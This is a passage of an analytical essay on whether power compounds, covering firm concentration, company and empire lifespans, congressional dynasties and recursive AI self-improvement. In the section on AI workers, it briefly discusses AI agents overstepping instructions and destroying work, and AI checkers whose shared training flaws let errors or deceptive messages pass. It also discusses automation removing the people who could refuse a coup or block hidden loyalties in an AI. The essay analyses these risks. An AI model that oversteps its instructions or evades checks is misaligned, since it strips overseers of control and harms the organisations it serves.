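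Assets are also an imperfect measure of power. The top 1 per cent of firms by employment had 55 per cent of workers in 1979 and around 60 per cent in the 2010s, a much smaller rise than in assets. A chain that opens shops in new towns can raise national concentration while giving local customers more choice, and Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power. The top 0.1 per cent also contains about 5,800 companies, so if together they hold 88 per cent of assets, the average company holds about 0.015 per cent. Studies of only the 20 or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends.

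### How long listed companies last

Unlike the tax statistics, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) follows individual firms. It covers more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, and counts a company as born when it first reported sales and dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's chance of dying in a given year was roughly the same whatever its age. Half of a typical group disappeared within about ten years, and at that rate only one in 32 would last fifty years.

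The half-life depends on how researchers treat companies that were still alive when the records ended. Leaving them out removes the companies that last longest, so the resulting estimate of 7 years is too low. Methods that include them give 10.5 to 11.9 years. The database also contains very few deaths before 1975, which suggests it left out companies that failed early on. When Daepp and colleagues used only later years, their estimates changed by less than two years.

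A company's risk of dying is a measure of how persistent its position is. If power made a firm's position ever more secure, old companies should be safer than young ones. But old companies should be safer on average even if each company's risk stayed constant, because the weak tend to die first. Suppose half of all companies have a 4 per cent chance of dying each year and the other half a 16 per cent chance. The average risk falls from 10 per cent at the start to 6.5 per cent ten years later, since most of the survivors belong to the safer half. Among companies of unequal strength, an average risk that stays flat with age therefore suggests that the individual company's risk rises somewhat as it ages.

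Size seems to protect companies, since those that were larger at birth lived longer. Something must then offset that protection as successful companies grow. Daepp and colleagues discuss two possible causes from earlier research. Old firms may accumulate rules and stale relationships that make them slow to change, or they may adapt so well to one market that a shift in demand ruins them.

A constant yearly risk of death, like ordinary upkeep, slows growth without lowering k. Death in this study also seldom means failure. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. An acquired company's factories and most of its staff may carry on under the new owner, so the study can't show how often corporate power is lost. It also doesn't describe what happens to market leaders, who are a small minority of listed companies.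 The study includes 160 companies that reported sales in all sixty years.

### Whether holding office leads to more office

Nearly 9 per cent of the people who served in the US Congress between 1789 and 1996 had a relative there before them. The Breckinridge family alone supplied 17 members. As with rich investors, the cause is unclear, because these families may pass on power or just talent and ambition.

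*Political Dynasties* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder, 2009) separated the two explanations with a natural experiment. It compared members of the House of Representatives who won their first attempt at re-election by less than 2.5 per cent of the vote with members who lost by less than that. Luck largely decides races this close, so the two groups' families should be equally talented. The groups were similar on eleven of the twelve background characteristics compared. Of the 267 narrow winners, 8.2 per cent later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6 per cent of the 253 narrow losers.

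Some of the losers later returned to Congress, so this comparison understates the effect of staying in office. After adjusting for that, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that serving more than one term raises the chance of a relative following by about 6 percentage points, roughly doubling it. They got a similar but less precise result using a different source of luck, which was how well other members of the same party did in the same state and year.

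This is the cleanest historical evidence that power causes later power, which means that feedback is positive (k is above 0). Members who stayed on after their first term served at least one extra term, and this gave their relatives, on average, an extra third of a two-year term in Congress. If relatives passed on the advantage at the same rate, one extra term would lead to a third of a term in the next generation, a ninth in the one after, and about half a term in total across all later generations. The advantage would shrink with each generation instead of building up.

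Each further term also brings less benefit the longer a member has served, and the curve Dal Bó and colleagues fitted is flat by about the seventh term. Both results suggest that k is below 1 for this kind of power. Established dynasties may do somewhat better, because the estimate of a third of a term leaves out members who had a relative in Congress before them.

The study also found that dynastic members were less likely than others to have held public office before entering Congress, and did not have longer careers there. They were more likely to represent the state where they were born. This suggests that they inherited local contacts and a familiar name more than a drive to accumulate power.

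Such assets are worth less where rivals are strong. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that if the two parties had been evenly matched in every state since 1880, 4.7 per cent of new members of Congress would have come from dynasties, instead of the actual 7.7 per cent. The share of members from dynasties has also fallen, from 11 per cent before 1859 to 7 per cent after 1966. Politics is still unusually hereditary. Members elected in the 1990s were at least 350 times as likely to have had a father in Congress as they would have been by chance, while doctors were 24 times as likely to have had a father who was a doctor.

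A seat in one legislature is a narrow measure of power. A former member's children might become lobbyists, governors or company directors, and the study would count none of this. The study also can't show what happens where an office-holder can appoint his successor.

### The growth and death of empires

The longest data series on states measures their territory. In *Size and duration of empires* (1978), the political scientist Rein Taagepera listed the areas of the world's three largest states at intervals of 50 or 100 years from 3000 BC onwards. He had already found that several fairly isolated empires, including Rome, the Ottoman Empire and Russia, grew roughly along a logistic curve, with a k of about 1 at first and a ceiling later.

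The ceiling on the size of empires has risen over time, with sudden increases that Taagepera dated to around 2800 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He attributed them to the emergence of cities, better ways of delegating power and faster communication. Better delegation and faster communication fit the theory of control loss, since both would let a ruler's orders reach further. Over the whole five thousand years, the size of the largest empires has approached the Earth's total land area, again roughly along a logistic curve. The approach has been so slow that he thought a world state was still many centuries away.

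These curves are weaker evidence for early compounding than they seem. Taagepera selected states because they became large, so a state that conquered one neighbour and then stalled would barely appear in his data. Area is also a poor measure of power, since an empire that expands into desert or tundra gains a lot of land but few taxpayers or soldiers.

The list of empires is also incomplete. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) objects that the list relies on research from the 1970s, which summarised older work. When Peter Turchin and colleagues checked more recent atlases for a 2006 article, they added eight empires, including the Guptas and the Marathas in South Asia, bringing the total to 62.

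Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied how long empires lasted rather than how large they grew, and found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The 41 empires he studied lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. If the risk was constant, that average implies that half of them ended within about 150 years. However, a sample this small might not reveal a moderate change in risk with age.

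A later study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues did find such a change. According to Resilience, it used two datasets, and in both the risk of a state's ending rose during the first two centuries and then stayed high. This result is more credible than the earlier one because it rests on more data. Neither study found that empires became safer as they aged. If empires compounded their power for as long as they lasted, something else must have offset the security this gave them.

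Lifespans also depend on what counts as the end of an empire. A conqueror may keep the tax system, the officials and even the capital of the state he defeats, so historians may record either a new empire or a new dynasty of the old one. Taagepera's companion paper, *Size and duration of empires growth-decline curves, 3000 to 600 b.c*, includes an explicit rule for telling successive empires apart, but a different rule would give different lifespans.

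### How often rivals stopped a rising state

Neighbours can also stop an empire's growth by combining against it. The usual example is modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues looked at other parts of the world, using eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. They concluded that the cases contradict any theory in which groups of states tend towards balance. In ancient China, for example, rival states repeatedly allied against Qin, but their alliances fell apart, and Qin had conquered them all by 221 BC.

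These cases are about concentration. They suggest that the obstacles to forming coalitions are serious in practice, so a rising power's neighbours can't rely on the balance of power to restore itself. But the cases can be explained without a k above 1. If its neighbours fail to cooperate, a state can conquer them one at a time, even if each conquest adds proportionally less to its strength than the one before.

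Eight cases are too few to estimate reliably how often balancing works. Early successes of balancing are also easy to miss, because historians may never think of a state as a potential hegemon if its neighbours stopped it while it was still a middling power.

### A concentrated system without a permanent leader

American business has become more concentrated over the past century, while a typical listed company lasts about a decade. Both can be true because the largest firms can be replaced without their combined share falling. Suppose ten firms hold half of an industry, and each has an even chance of losing its place in any ten-year period. After thirty years, only one or two of the original ten are likely to be left. If each newcomer takes over the share of the firm it replaces, the top ten still hold half, and if newcomers are a little larger, concentration rises.

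Gibrat's law produces both turnover among the largest firms and rising concentration. In the earlier example, the largest firm is four times the size of each of the next ten. After two more rounds, there is a one in four chance that bad luck has shrunk it to 256, and two or three of those ten will probably have grown to 1,024. Concentration across the whole population still continues to rise.

When a large company buys a smaller one, the smaller company's record ends and the buyer's share grows. The same merger therefore counts towards turnover in one study and concentration in the other.

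The Chinese throne is an extreme case of the same pattern. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor who had ruled for thirty years was as likely to lose the throne in the next year as one who had just gained it. He was also older and closer to a natural death, so his political position may have become more secure even though his overall risk of losing the throne did not fall. The office remained supreme for two thousand years, though most emperors held it only briefly.

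High turnover is therefore weak evidence that power is dispersed. It is better evidence against feedback in which one party eventually receives every further gain, as in the balls-in-bins model when the exponent is above 1. But even that feedback might not produce a permanent leader if new technology or a war changes which assets matter. For example, a retailer's city-centre shops may give it little advantage once customers buy online, and a new leader can then build an equally large market share. Similarly, a few developers could control the AI market even if the leading model changes often.

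## Would AI workers remove the limits on organisational size?

Past firms and states all relied on people to carry out orders, and most limits on an organisation's size follow from that. People misunderstand instructions, know things that head office doesn't, and can refuse to cooperate. AI agents, systems that use software tools to complete long tasks on their own, might replace people in much of this work. Some of the limits would then weaken, and organisations could keep growing past the point where they used to stall.

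### Less lost between layers

In Williamson's model, control loss builds up because orders and reports pass through many people. Copies of one AI system have the same training, so they should interpret an instruction in much the same way. One copy can also give another its complete working notes instead of a summary.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* is an online essay about whether AI could make one company or government too strong for any coalition to restrain. One reader argues in the comments that copies of one AI can probably coordinate much better than people, which would remove the diseconomies of scale that have limited large organisations. Another reader adds that this holds both for AIs that defer to their operators, which can delegate to copies of themselves, and for AIs with good values, which can trust copies that share those values.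 Research that makes AI safer would then also make organisations of AI agents more effective.

The earlier example of control loss assumed that each manager directs five people and each link passes on 90 per cent of what the leader intended. Raising that to 99 per cent has this effect:

| Layers | Workers | Output at 90% | Output at 99% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 91 | 121 | 33% |
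| 7 | 15,625 | 8,300 | 14,700 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.95 million | 757,000 | 1.78 million | 136% |

The returns exponent, k, rises from 0.93 to 0.994. If AI workers cost as much as the people they replace, and prices stay the same, the most profitable firm grows from seven layers to 74. It would have about 10⁵¹ workers, more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so some other limit would stop the firm long before control loss did.

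However, better communication can't raise this exponent above 1. An organisation that loses nothing between layers still gets only ten times the output from ten times the workers. Size alone would widen a lead only if something else made each worker more productive in a large organisation than in a small one.

The 99 per cent is also only an assumption. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents often did no better than a single agent, and sometimes did worse. They take this to suggest that one strong system could replace a team, which would favour centralisation for a different reason. But the research also counts against the idea that agents coordinate almost perfectly, at least for the models of that time.

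### A centre that can use local knowledge

Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that some knowledge never reaches the centre. AI can record more of that knowledge, but even when managers at head office have the facts about every branch, they still have to think about them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this capacity to process information as a separate limit. They cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second, while the AI models of 2025 could take in hundreds of pages at once.

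In their model, a headquarters oversees N branches but can process information about only q of them, and it gains from coordination only in those q. Let f again be the fraction of the value of her effort that a local manager could achieve alone. If all managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when coordination multiplies the value of their effort by more than

(N/q) × (1 + f(N + 1)/(N − 1))

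Suppose there are 100 branches and f is one half. If headquarters can handle 20 of them, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 7.6, which few businesses could achieve. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of 1.5 is enough.

Firms began to centralise decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop manager when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples, and the manager's job was to carry out the plan.

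The same technology can also help the branches. If a franchise's expertise in purchasing and marketing can be put into software, a café manager with a copy may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this, though they expect centralisation to prevail wherever the branches' decisions depend heavily on one another.

A harder problem for the centre is that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. A café manager finds out whether her neighbourhood wants late breakfasts by serving them. A central AI could run the same trial, so this isn't an argument for independent owners. But the AI would still have to wait for customers to react, however much computing power it had.

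Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other cases that favour deciding on the spot, such as rare situations with little past data and emergencies that leave no time to consult the centre. They expect such cases to shrink as a share of the economy as AI improves. That seems plausible for rare situations, since better systems may learn from fewer examples. It is less plausible for emergencies, because the speed of light limits how quickly messages can reach the centre and return.

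### Fewer people who can refuse

A ruler who needs people to carry out orders has to keep them willing. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can work slowly, and employees can resign or talk to journalists. If machines did these jobs, the ruler would need fewer people's consent.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting the plan. The chance that none of them does is about 0.6 per cent. If automation cuts the number of officers to five, that chance rises to 77 per cent. This calculation assumes that officers decide independently. Real officers watch one another and often all join or all hold back, but a plot with fewer participants still has fewer chances to fail.

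The same reasoning applies inside companies. An executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty to himself into a widely used AI system would have to get it past the engineers who train and test the system. If AI agents did that work on his orders, there might be nobody to object.

Automation may save a ruler little money, even if it greatly reduces the number of supporters he needs. In the simplified model of political survival, a leader whose coalition is a tenth of the selectorate must spend 11 per cent of revenue to keep it loyal. If the coalition shrinks to a thousandth of the selectorate, he must still spend 10 per cent, because a challenger can offer the whole revenue to those few supporters. He avoids this cost only if he needs no supporters at all.

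The effect on growth could be larger. An AI administrator that reliably obeyed the capital would not try to keep a distant province for itself, as a governor with his own army might. Each new province would therefore be no harder for an empire to hold than the last.

But the ruler would then depend on the people who train the AI, maintain it, and supply its chips and electricity. There may be few of them, but each could do more damage by withdrawing support than an ordinary soldier could. Those who train the AI also decide whether it refuses unlawful orders. An army of AI systems that all refused would be a stronger check on the ruler than a human army in which some soldiers obey.

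Power that depends on fewer people is also easier to steal. A rival who seizes an automated company needs only control of its computers, and doesn't have to persuade a staff of engineers to stay. An enemy also needs to bribe or threaten fewer people. Automation may therefore help a ruler gain power without making that power more secure.

### Control loss in a new form

The argument so far assumes AI agents do as they are told. But training may give an agent goals its designers did not intend, or an agent may overstep its instructions to finish a task.

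In Williamson's model, effort that departs from the leader's intentions is wasted. At 99 per cent compliance per link, six links waste about 6 per cent of the work. But an AI agent with access to a company's accounts and computers can also destroy useful work. If each misdirected unit of work destroyed ten useful units, the organisation would keep only about 36 per cent of its potential output. A very low rate of departure from instructions can therefore do more damage than the ordinary slackness of human staff.

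Organisations usually deal with such problems by having someone else check the work. In the earlier example, a second reporting line raised the share passed on from 90 to 99 per cent, but only because the two lines failed independently. Two copies of the same AI system share any flaws from their training. If those flaws cause half of each copy's failures, both copies fail together about one time in twenty, and the second line raises the share passed on to only about 95 per cent.

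Shared flaws also make failures larger. If copies of one AI system handle tax cases in every office and the system misreads a new rule, it gets every case the rule covers wrong, while a clerk who made the same mistake would get only his own cases wrong. A fraudster who finds a message that deceives one copy can send it to all of them.

A company could have its agents' work checked by systems from other developers, whose flaws are likely to differ. But it would give up some of the ease of coordinating identical copies, since the checker might interpret instructions differently and couldn't assume the other agents were trustworthy. Human organisations face a similar trade-off between coordinating easily and catching mistakes when they hire people who think alike.

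### When rivals have the same tools

Most organisations will rent their AI from a few developers, so a leader's competitors can usually rent it too. Equal access can still widen the lead, because a large organisation has more layers and so gains more when less gets lost between them. In the table, the seven-layer firm produces about 91 times as much as the four-layer firm when 90 per cent gets through each layer, and about 121 times as much when 99 per cent does.

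*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that start-ups often beat big companies by being leaner and quicker. If a big company can set up a team of agents within hours to do a whole start-up's work, the start-up loses that advantage.

Large companies are also adopting the tools faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

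Cheaper coordination doesn't necessarily favour large firms. AI agents could lower the cost of managing staff, but also the cost of using the market, by finding suppliers, negotiating contracts and checking deliveries. By Coase's reasoning, firms would grow only if internal costs fell by more than market costs.

The McKinsey survey offers a little evidence on this. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. At least in software, some firms now do work they used to buy from others.

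AI may also help coalitions. AI agents could negotiate faster and settle some of the disputes that keep weaker rivals from combining, even if the agents came from different developers. But if copies of one system coordinate better with each other than with other systems, a developer that kept its best system to itself would have an advantage over rivals that had no access to that system.

### What firms have achieved so far

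Studies from 2026 measure how much AI raises output in organisations that people still run. None directly tests whether AI lets an organisation grow without losing efficiency, but they show which stages hold output back once AI speeds up the others.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

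Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months for other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and other methods put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 per cent. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the gains were larger. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

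The extra code then had to pass through review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. This fits the older theory of control loss, in which output grows while the attention of those in charge stays much the same.

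The gains also took a lot of computing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. In a feedback loop, this link from spending to output would have an elasticity of roughly 0.18. The true figure may be higher, because the comparison leaves out the cost of another tool that developers were switching from.

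Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the production process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by about 40 per cent. The rise was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 per cent with agents that work unsupervised. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and software releases by 30 per cent.

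They attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because somebody still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide what to release. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-boosted output and human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when the two can only be used in fixed proportions. A value of 0.25 means extra code is a poor replacement for people's time.

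To see how strong this bottleneck is, suppose that at first 1 per cent more code leads to 0.5 per cent more releases, that the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is 0.25, and that human effort stays the same. Doubling the code then raises releases by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises them by just under 26 per cent, and no amount of code would raise them by more than 26 per cent.

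Profits show a similar gap. In the McKinsey survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. People tend to be poor judges of their own productivity, so the 80 per cent figure may be too high. The profit figure may understate what AI achieves, because when every firm in an industry cuts its costs equally, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

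### Why partial automation leaves the question open

These results come from processes in which people still do at least one necessary stage. In Demirer and colleagues' model, that remaining human effort limits the gains. If AI output needed no human review at any stage, the gains in their model would have no limit, since more computing could produce more of everything.

Today's small gains therefore fit two very different forecasts. If humans always do at least one stage of the work, the gains will stay modest however good AI becomes at the other stages. If AI eventually takes over every stage, the gains could stay modest for years and then rise sharply when it takes over the last one.

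When review became the bottleneck at the software company, automated review overtook human review within months, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss defects that take longer to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. It is still unclear whether the AI reviewers did all of the human reviewers' job or left part of it undone.

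Customers may limit a firm's growth however much of its work it automates. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, which better AI could fix, or people may take time to discover and adopt new ones. If the second explanation is right, a fully automated software company could produce far more apps than its rivals and still have to compete with them for the same users' time.

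## Does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Unlike a retailer that automates its work, an AI developer sells the technology it automates with, so each better model can help build the next. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they use the term for anything from AI that helps people write code to AI that designs its successor alone. If any kind of power has a returns exponent, k, above 1, AI research is a likely candidate.

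### The loop, link by link

Better algorithms turn the same computing power into a more capable AI system. A more capable system gets more research done, and more research turns up better algorithms. But each discovery also uses up one of the easier ones. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

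The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms that one per cent more research effort can sustain as discoveries get harder. The other two numbers are ordinary elasticities. Under the rule for combining loops, the product exceeds 1 exactly when k does.

To quantify the links, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI compiles it by putting models' results from many tests on a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

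### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Models trained with three times as much computing power score about 7 ECI points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so raising the score by one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient.

They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, meaning staff plus computing power for experiments, have both tripled every year. If effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, a 15 per cent improvement in algorithms means that 15 per cent more effort is needed to keep up the pace. The same improvement also adds one point of capability. For the loop to break even, that point must raise research productivity, the amount of research that the same people and computers get done, by 15 per cent.

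This figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, which nobody observes directly. Researchers infer it from the gains in capability that extra computing power doesn't explain, and their estimates differ. If research effort tripled each year, the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite give these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Break-even gain in research productivity per ECI point |
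|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The lowest estimate covers only pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, while the two highest cover the whole process of building a model. The threshold moves the other way if research effort grew faster than assumed. For example, if effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold would be about 23 per cent.

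### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that they gain about fourfold from using Claude. If the gain was zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

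The fourfold figure was the median answer when Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, according to gentic.news. They were answering about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines two models. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated. Even an accurate answer would exaggerate the effect on research as a whole, because research needs more than people's work. If the true gain were twofold, each point would correspond to a gain of about 4 per cent. The gain over those 16 points would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

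However, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by 10 per cent in total and the next eight multiplied it by 3.6. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the later points would have raised productivity by more than 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

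The same number can also be estimated from a developer's accounts. If a developer spends its research budget efficiently, the response of research to capability equals the value of one ECI point, expressed as extra AI labour, multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI. Older estimates imply that one point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, running AI would have to take up at least half of the research budget on the higher estimate, and all of it on the lower. If it took up a tenth, the response would be only 1.5 to 3 per cent.

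No developer has published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for pay and experiments, so 9 per cent seems high. The share may rise soon, though. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

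The best historical evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research productivity had fallen in every field they examined, from farming to medicine. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but a doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

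That is a milder handicap than it sounds, because density doubled some twenty times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. If twice as many researchers find twice as much, these figures imply that the direct feedback from chip technology to its own progress had an exponent of about 0.8. On Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, effort had to triple for the efficiency of AI algorithms to triple. By the same reasoning, the direct feedback there is much weaker, with an exponent of about 0.

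The loop through AI capability adds to this. At 9 per cent a point, its strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which gives a k of 0.6. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, so that four times as many researchers find only twice as much, the same data give a k of about 0.8. On either assumption, k is still below 1, but much closer to it than it would be without AI.

### Compute, data and judgement

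Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of research work ten times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the automated part and 20 for the rest, so it is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered it when Claude began to write most of the company's code and human review became the constraint, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports.

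Under Amdahl's law, the feedback also weakens as AI improves, which is one way a growth spurt can end. At the start, making the automated part 1 per cent faster makes the whole project 0.8 per cent faster. Once that part is ten times faster, speeding it up by another 1 per cent makes the project less than 0.3 per cent faster.

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research has to become far more than twice as fast for overall progress to double its pace, because AI assistance doesn't directly provide more chips or data. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If compute keeps growing at that rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about fortyfold a year to double the overall pace, which is 3.4 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

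Experiments also need computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the company's chips with the existing researchers. Better-chosen experiments could make up for some of the shortage, but nobody knows how much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well research labour can replace computing power.

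Some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. The paper illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

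Developers can buy more chips if better models bring in more money. If one more ECI point raised a developer's revenue by 7 per cent (an invented figure) and the developer spent the extra money on training compute, this loop would have a strength of about 0.45. Adding the algorithm loop, at 0.6, would bring the total to just above 1. The 15 per cent threshold doesn't count this loop, so progress could keep accelerating below it. But making chips and building data centres takes much longer than writing new code. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

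Data may be a separate constraint. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the text that models learn from probably helps only once, while AI might be able to design an endless supply of new training exercises. These exercises work best for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that an acceleration could be confined to such "narrow" capabilities for some time. If AI research needs little beyond these capabilities, AI could keep improving AI without much effect on the rest of the economy.

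Judging which experiments to run is one of the harder things to automate, but AI is improving at it. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those researchers made during research sessions. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from about half for models from 2025. But choosing the next step within a project is easier than deciding which projects are worth starting.

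### Feedback against difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the contest between feedback and rising difficulty into a single ratio:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the proportional rise in research productivity that one more unit of capability could bring, and is unrelated to the constant in the growth law. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder with each unit. R works like the reproduction number of a disease. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects of the improvement die away.

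Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of research tasks. If the delay in the loop is negligible, the exponent for research per dollar is k = 1 + χa − σ, so R passes 1 exactly when k does. With a = 1, χ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, R is 1.2 and k is 1.1. If slow review cuts χ to 0.4, R falls to 0.8 and k to 0.9, although the AI is as capable as before.

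Adding staff and money doesn't change R, because it speeds up progress and the arrival of harder problems equally. A well-funded laboratory can therefore make very rapid progress with an R below 1, while one whose R has just passed 1 may progress at a pace that looks ordinary.

Burtsev also simulates a field with a fixed ceiling, where progress becomes harder as capability approaches it. The halfway mark stands for artificial general intelligence, or broad competence across many tasks, and the four-fifths mark for superintelligence. He sets the pace without feedback so that AI reaches the halfway mark in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and tries several invented values of a:

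| a | Highest R | Years to halfway mark | Further years to four-fifths mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In every run where R exceeds 1, it later drops back below 1 near the ceiling. How long the acceleration lasts depends on how much is left to discover, and a new approach to building AI could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration. Even in the run where R never exceeds 0.2, the second mark comes 22 years early. The dates mean little because no one has measured a, χ or σ, but the table shows that feedback can speed up progress a lot even when it doesn't sustain itself.

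Measuring one company's loop may also understate the feedback in the whole field. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their combined R is 1.1.

### How long each trip around the loop takes

When k is above 1, the growth law reaches infinity at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. But an AI system has to be finished before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time that one round of this feedback takes the generation time.

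Under the growth law, a stock of 2 that grows at a rate equal to its own square (k = 2) becomes infinite after half a period. If each trip around the loop takes a full period instead, the stock goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Its percentage growth rate still rises at every step, as it should with k above 1, but the stock is finite at every date.

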